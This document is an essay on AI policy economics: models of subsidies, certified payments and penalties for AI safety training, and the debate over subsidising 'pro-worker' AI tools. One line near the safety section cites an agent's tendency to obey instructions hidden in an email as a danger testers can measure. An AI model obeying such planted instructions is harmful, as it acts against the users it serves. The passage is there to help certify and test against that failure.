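In Tsoy's model, the effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. Suppose ten agencies each want their chatbot to have 100 units of effective safety training. The provider supplies 40, so each agency adds 60. If a subsidy to the provider leads it to supply 70, each agency adds only 30, and the chatbots are exactly as safe as before. The subsidy still saves the agencies money, and one provider may do the work more cheaply than ten agencies.

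While the agencies still do some of the training, the government would have to subsidise them to make the chatbot safer. A subsidy to the provider increases the total amount of training only once the provider does all of it. A government that looked only at the provider's budget could not tell whether its subsidy had increased the total.

A minimum standard can also apply to either the provider's model or the finished chatbot. If it applies to the provider's model, the agencies again reduce their own training, and the total rises only if the standard requires more than the agencies originally wanted. If the finished chatbot must reach 120 units, the total rises from 100 to 120, whoever does the work. In Tsoy's model, neither standard ever makes the chatbot less safe.

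Standards cost the government little, but they reduce companies' profits. If standards are too strict, agencies may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies increase both safety training and profits, but the government has to pay for them. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of the provider's subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit.

These conclusions generously assume that officials enforce the standards perfectly, that additional safety training never makes a model less useful, and that there is only one provider and no race to build a more powerful system. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, so governments can't use the analysis to decide how much to pay to prevent them. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, allow for a disaster, but they study taxes and bans on risky uses of a technology, not subsidies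 for making it safer.

### Paying only for a certified level of safety

Jensen's group later studied conditional payments. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, which summarizes this work, compares three policies for developers in a race. The first is a discount on compute that developers may use only for safety research. The second is a discount on all their compute if an auditor certifies that their plans will achieve a required level of safety. The third is a penalty for developers that fail to reach that level.

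The certified subsidy, the penalty and the discount on safety research all do more for safety than an unrestricted subsidy. The first two can also be much better than the discount on both safety and cost. The summary gives no figures, so the robustness of this ranking is hard to judge.

The policies rank in this order because a developer can accept cheap safety research and still spend its own money on the race. It is less free to do so when it must reach a certain level of safety to be paid. The auditor must judge what the developer plans to do once it has the subsidy, not how careful it was in the past. Otherwise a careful developer might use the money to race faster, or its rivals might take more risks in response.

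Developers might even welcome penalties for cutting corners on safety. Each may prefer a race in which everyone is careful, but fear losing to a rival that isn't. A penalty lets them be careful without that fear, but only if it is large enough to reliably deter rivals.

### Which proposals the models support

None of this work supports making compute cheaper for every AI developer as a safety measure. The tax credits for safety research are better, since they resemble the discount on safety research. They also pay for knowledge that other developers can use, which is a good reason to keep the publication rule. Neither Tsoy's model nor the race model includes this benefit. But the value of a credit depends on how safety research is defined, and the developer has an incentive to stretch the definition.

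Arbel's credit for buyers is closer to a certified subsidy, because a system has to meet a standard before its customers can claim it. Developers would benefit only while they kept their certification, and the credit would reward several safe developers rather than just one. Its main weakness is that someone has to write a standard that systems won't meet through general progress alone.

The ZEW scheme also pays for a result, but it pays only the first developer to reach it. That could be a problem if any developer can cause a disaster. If two developers each have a 10% chance of causing one, the total risk is 19%. A prize that reduces the winner's risk to 1% still leaves a total of about 11%, nearly all of it from the loser. Rehse and colleagues mention that the EU could require winners to make their models open source, which would help the loser catch up on safety. Paying every developer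 that reached the milestone would be more expensive but would give the slower developer a reason to keep trying.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also propose taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers, which would work partly as a penalty. But a developer that had received $25 million would risk losing only that amount, which is small for a company hoping to win a race worth billions. Their 2025 draft also included tax surcharges on companies that failed to meet safety standards. Arbel's later essay concentrates on rewards, arguing that mandates and penalties have little political support. That may be realistic, but it leaves out one of the two policies that the follow-up research found most effective.

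More safety research may also achieve less than a slower race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race at full speed and use 5% of their compute for safety. Making them all use 25% for safety lowers the risk to about 54%. A common limit on how much compute they use for capability research lowers it to about 4%, but powerful AI then takes 69 months to arrive instead of 18.

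The 75% figure is a scenario rather than an estimate, and the result depends heavily on how useful extra safety research is. In Gan's model, five times as much compute for safety makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. A subsidy that led to a breakthrough might do much more, but a tax credit that raised safety budgets by a quarter would be a far smaller change than the one Gan studied.

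The policies that do best in these models (certified subsidies, penalties and minimum standards) all depend on an auditor who can tell how safe a system is. A government could start by attaching modest payments to narrow certificates for dangers that testers can already measure, such as an agent's tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email. It could also fund better tests, and raise the payments once independent teams confirm that systems with higher scores fail less often in real use.

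## AI tools that complement workers

Safety-oriented AI products also include tools that extend what people can do, but a company may have little reason to buy one if it can replace its staff instead. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), offers the best-developed plan for encouraging such tools. It defines a technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

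### Five kinds of technology

Expertise earns high pay only if somebody needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States a crossing guard typically earns about $40,000 a year and a controller about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, while a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of supervised practice.

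Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by how they change the value of expertise and the share of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting (speeds up workers' existing tasks) | Electric cable stripper that replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
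| Capital-augmenting (improves an existing machine) | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating (takes over workers' tasks) | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling (lets less expert workers do experts' tasks) | Clip-on blood-oxygen meter that replaces a laboratory test | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Up or down |
| New task-creating (requires expertise nobody needed before) | Fibre-optic networks | Up | Up |

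A tool that makes workers faster can hurt them because it may lower the price of their work. If electricians wire twice as many offices in a day but the price per office falls by 60%, their daily earnings fall by 20%.

On this account, only technology that creates new tasks is "unambiguously pro-worker". It has mattered a great deal, since more than six in ten Americans at work in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. But the new tasks must require scarce expertise to pay well. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and they paid poorly because most people could learn them quickly.

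New tasks may also go to different people from those who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional and managerial jobs that often required a degree. New tasks can therefore help workers as a group without helping a typist or welder whose job was automated.

### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The United States has about 161,000 aircraft mechanics and avionics technicians, with median pay of $79,000. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy for them.

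The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through every step of a repair. Airlines would no longer need to pay $79,000 for skills the software supplies. Passengers might get cheaper tickets, and people in lower-paid jobs could become mechanics, but existing mechanics would earn less.

The AMT Assistant works with trained aircraft mechanics, who send it photographs and diagnostic data. It suggests tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and provides realistic practice cases. Mechanics could use it to fix rarer and more difficult faults. It would also narrow the gap between novices and veterans by letting novices do work that airlines used to reserve for veterans.

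AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so the newly trained mechanics don't compete with existing workers. AMT Liftoff is the only one of the three tools that clearly meets the definition, and Acemoglu and colleagues concede that such cases may be rare. It also depends on a growing space industry. A government could pay for the training software, but that wouldn't create spacecraft maintenance jobs for the trainees.

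### Why companies might choose automation anyway

If the Assistant makes mechanics more productive, an airline should want to buy it without a subsidy. One reason the airline might not is that automation can increase profits even when it wastes resources. Suppose a factory pays its staff $6 million a year because they know how to make a popular product, although they could earn only $4 million elsewhere. Machines could do the same work for $5 million a year. The owners would save $1 million a year by switching to machines, but the staff would lose $2 million. The economy would be $1 million poorer, because machines costing $5 million would free labour worth only $4 million.

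Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Managers in conflict with a trade union may also want to depend less on its members.

Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading AI companies have built their businesses around selling it, and start-ups that hope to sell tools to those companies, or be bought by them, tend to focus on it too. Many AI researchers also see artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that outperform people at most valuable work, as the field's highest goal. Someone who expects AGI soon has little reason to spend years developing a tool that helps workers such as electricians do their jobs.

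These are plausible reasons for a shortage, but Acemoglu and colleagues have no figures on how AI investment divides between the two kinds of tool, and they describe their evidence as anecdotal. The abstract of the Brookings version says that market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI. The National Bureau of Economic Research version says that they "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better.

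### Policies that would create customers

Four of the plan's nine policies could help form a market fairly directly: public demand in health care and education, grants, competitive prizes and tax reform. The other five are more AI expertise in government, stricter competition policy, a greater say for workers, legal protection for expertise that companies use to train AI, and looser licensing rules.

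Government is the largest potential source of demand for these tools. Americans spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and government insurance programmes paid 43% of it. Public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Agencies could set goals for AI that supports teachers and nurses, and buy tools that meet those goals. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, could also pay for more treatment by nurse practitioners who use AI.

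The government has spread a technology this way before. About 10% of American hospitals had electronic health records when Congress passed a law in 2009 that rewarded hospitals for adopting them and penalised those that didn't. Within a decade nearly all hospitals had them. That shows public money can get hospitals to install software, but not that the software made anyone's skills more valuable. A school district short of money might buy an AI teaching aid and then hire fewer teachers. AI that helps nurses do doctors' work is also expertise-levelling under the plan's own classification, although patients could benefit greatly.

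Grants could pay for research on how people and AI work together, which is necessary because some combinations of a person and an AI system perform worse than either does alone. The federal government invested close to $3 billion a year in AI research between 2022 and 2024, so even a modest share of that would help.

Acemoglu and colleagues want competitive prizes, like those run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, so that officials don't have to choose one design in advance. They doubt that American politics would tolerate the many failures of publicly funded companies that such contests usually involve.

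A prize also needs a suitable test. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) identifies benchmarks and public rankings as one way the field steers its research. Judges could compare how well nurses do with and without an AI tool, instead of testing the AI alone. They could then take the tool away and check whether the nurses had learned anything.

The tax proposal would remove an existing advantage for automation. Suppose a task costs $100,000 in wages or $110,000 in software. If the tax rate is 25% on wages and 5% on software, the worker costs the company $125,000 and the software $115,500, so the company buys the software even though it costs more before tax. At 15% on both, the worker costs $115,000 and the software $126,500. Officials wouldn't have to judge which tools are pro-worker. But the higher tax on software would also make the AMT Assistant more expensive, so the reform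 would discourage wasteful automation without creating much demand for better tools.

Acemoglu's *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026) also proposes publicly subsidised demonstration projects and a market in which experts could sell high-quality data. Its example is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech-recognition program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers got little from the technology for two decades, partly because of company takeovers and compatibility problems. A demonstration project might shorten such delays. The federal order for cars with airbags did so by giving Ford a reason to finish a design.

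### How a temporary subsidy can redirect research

The theory behind such policies is called directed technical change. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, developed it for energy. In their model, goods come from a clean sector and a dirty one, and each scientist chooses which sector's machines to improve. If research is equally likely to succeed in both, the choice depends on this ratio:

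profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

Here p is the price of each sector's output, L is the number of workers who use its machines, and A is the quality of its existing technology. The subscripts stand for clean and dirty, and α measures the importance of machines in production. An improvement earns more in a sector where output sells for a higher price and more workers will use the new machine. Better existing technology gives researchers more to build on.

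High prices usually favour the backward sector, while the larger market and better technology favour the advanced one. Which side wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty goods when their relative price changes. Leaving out a small adjustment for improvements made in the current year, the formula becomes:

profit ratio = (A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1))

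Suppose α is one-third, ε is 3, and clean technology is half as good as dirty technology. Clean research then earns only about 40% as much as dirty research. Scientists choose the dirty sector, its lead grows, and clean research becomes even less attractive.

To reverse this, the government has to multiply the profits from clean research by about 2.5 at first. If clean technology then improves by 7% a year, it catches up in a little over ten years. After that, clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy, so the government can end it.

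If the government instead waits until clean technology is only a quarter as good, it has to multiply profits by more than six and keep paying for about 20 years. The economy also grows more slowly while scientists work on the weaker technology. It would take three years to match one year of growth from dirty research with the smaller gap, and six years with the larger one.

All of this requires buyers to be willing to switch between the two goods. If the goods are complements, meaning that people need them together (ε below 1), scientists already prefer the less advanced sector, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on where they work. With α at one-third and ε between 1 and 1.5, scientists stay in the clean sector after the subsidy ends, but the subsidy doesn't prevent an environmental disaster, because a richer economy buys more of both goods and dirty production keeps growing.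 A temporary subsidy prevents disaster only if ε is at least 1.5 and the environment starts in good enough condition.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues consider renewable energy highly substitutable for fossil fuels if people can store and transport it efficiently. The history of solar power fits the theory fairly well, since solar projects began winning contracts without subsidies after years of support. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, also find ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices. This supports the claim that incentives can redirect research, but it is weaker evidence that research will stay redirected after the incentives end.

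### How far the energy comparison applies to AI

Acemoglu has suggested applying the same approach to AI. *On AI and Jobs*, an interview summary, mentions an "AI disruption reduction act" modelled on climate legislation.

The comparison works best for tools that do the same job. An airline could use either the Automator or the Assistant to keep its planes flying, so these are close substitutes. Liftoff trains spacecraft mechanics, which doesn't get any aircraft repaired. Automation can also increase the need for new expertise, since somebody has to install and maintain the robots. In that case automation and new expertise are partly complements, and the model gives less reason to expect a temporary subsidy to have a lasting effect.

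Different AI tools also have much more technology in common than a solar panel and a coal plant do. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe pro-worker AI as a different way of using AI, not a separate technology. They compare Empowerment Companion, an assistant that gives cleaners advice and checks their work, with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little technically, and admit that an employer could turn the first into something like the second.

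A better language model could improve both kinds of tool, so assistants may not fall steadily further behind while governments hesitate. Delay may therefore do less harm than in the energy model. But a subsidy's success is also less secure, because every time a mechanic corrects the Assistant, the airline gains data that could help it build the Automator. The subsidy might end up paying for an assistant whose data is later used to replace its users. Contracts could limit how employers use such data, which is one reason to combine subsidies with the proposed protection for workers' expertise.

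### What happened when workers got such tools

One of the clearest successes comes from a Chinese food-delivery platform. Couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building, so couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews than colleagues with similar experience. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that converts between speech and text. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite a 2025 study that found the chatbot closed the gap in reviews. Couriers with hearing impairments then did better than other couriers, probably because they tended to have more experience.

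In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool solved about 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced agents improved most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The tool had learned from the best agents' conversations, so it spread their expertise to colleagues who might compete with them.

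Schools might benefit from the same effect. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests to human tutors what to say next. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. The classroom tool that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe doesn't exist yet, but they are helping to develop it and plan to evaluate it first in an Indian state.

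The other examples have weaker evidence behind them. Engineers at Schneider Electric reportedly halved the time they spend on maintenance reports by using an AI assistant, but nobody has data on their wages. If customers don't order more reports, the company may need fewer engineers. At the US patent office, almost 80% of examiners had used AI search by June 2024, but this doesn't show that their skills became more valuable.

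AI assistance can also weaken the skills it is supposed to support. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before they started using AI and 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the drop. Still, a public health service that buys such a tool should check how its doctors perform without it.

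These studies provide good evidence that AI can help workers perform better, which is reason enough for a school or hospital to buy some of these tools. They provide much less evidence that the tools are pro-worker in the sense the plan requires, and none of them shows that employers went on to hire more people or raise pay.

### Critics of the plan

Some critics think that replacing workers is often desirable. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that automation raises living standards by producing more with less labour, and that many of the jobs it removes are dull or painful. It cites a government survey in which about 66% of Americans who had lost long-held jobs had found new ones. Among those aged 25 to 54, 74.5% had, and most who returned to full-time work earned at least as much as before.

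ITIF is right that a job loss is usually temporary, though in the same survey a quarter of people in their prime working years were without a job. But ITIF exaggerates in accusing the three economists of rejecting every technology that doesn't create new tasks. They write that there is fundamentally nothing wrong with automation and that consumers benefit from it. They object that companies do too much of it compared with creating new tasks.

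Acemoglu made the same distinction in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026). Cowen cited a French study in which automation had not reduced labour's share of income. Acemoglu answered that automation clearly reduces that share within firms and industries, although the effect on a whole economy is harder to see. He added that a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean lower wages.

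Other critics doubt that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will help workers. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches and moved their tellers into customer service. Cowen likewise noted that new tasks often come from machines. Acemoglu agreed but added that employers have a choice. Japanese and South Korean car makers redesigned jobs to create new tasks when they introduced robots, but American companies did not. If he is right, help with redesigning jobs may matter as much as the choice of tool.

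EIG prefers to help workers displaced by automation. When American telephone companies installed automatic switches, many operators lost their jobs, and those who found new ones tended to earn less. Young women who entered the labour market later did not suffer lasting harm, because other industries hired them. Support for displaced workers would have helped the operators without requiring anyone to predict how telephone technology would develop. Such support is sensible alongside almost any of the other policies, but it doesn't give developers a reason to build better tools.

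The economist Joshua Gans points out a more basic problem with the definition. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives it to more people may lower its price. Education does this too. Literate people lost an advantage when everyone learned to read, yet few would call universal schooling bad for workers.

Even when more people learn a skill, their pay for it can rise if demand grows faster than supply, as it might for spacecraft mechanics. But a grant officer would have to forecast both supply and demand, which is much harder than checking whether a tool works. In the interview with Cowen, Acemoglu described pro-worker AI more simply as AI that lets workers do new or more sophisticated things. This definition doesn't rely on the comparison with schooling and is easier to test. But it also covers expertise-levelling tools, which may lower some experts' pay, so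 meeting the definition no longer means that everyone benefits.

Gans also objects that most of the nine policies don't follow from a specific market failure. This is only partly fair, because equal tax rates would correct a specific distortion, the tax code's bias towards equipment. Automation to avoid paying high wages is another specific problem, but grants and prizes do little about it. Grants are easier to justify as payment for research that other developers can copy. Public purchasing makes sense when a tool benefits pupils or patients, whether or not it raises the pay of teachers or nurses.

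The plan also has critics on the left. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) supports the aim but calls Acemoglu's proposals "all too vague". Acemoglu told Cowen that public policy should come after a change in what technology companies aspire to build, and should play only a supporting role. He also rejected the idea of a regulator who would permit only pro-worker AI. At The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Autor spoke of steering AI "modestly".

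Grants and government purchases need not raise fears of a ban, because developers could still build whatever they liked with their own money. Officials would still have to choose which tools to fund or buy. They could avoid most of the dispute over which tools complement workers by paying for results they can observe, such as more accurate repairs or better-taught pupils, and by checking later what happened to the workers' pay, skills and jobs.
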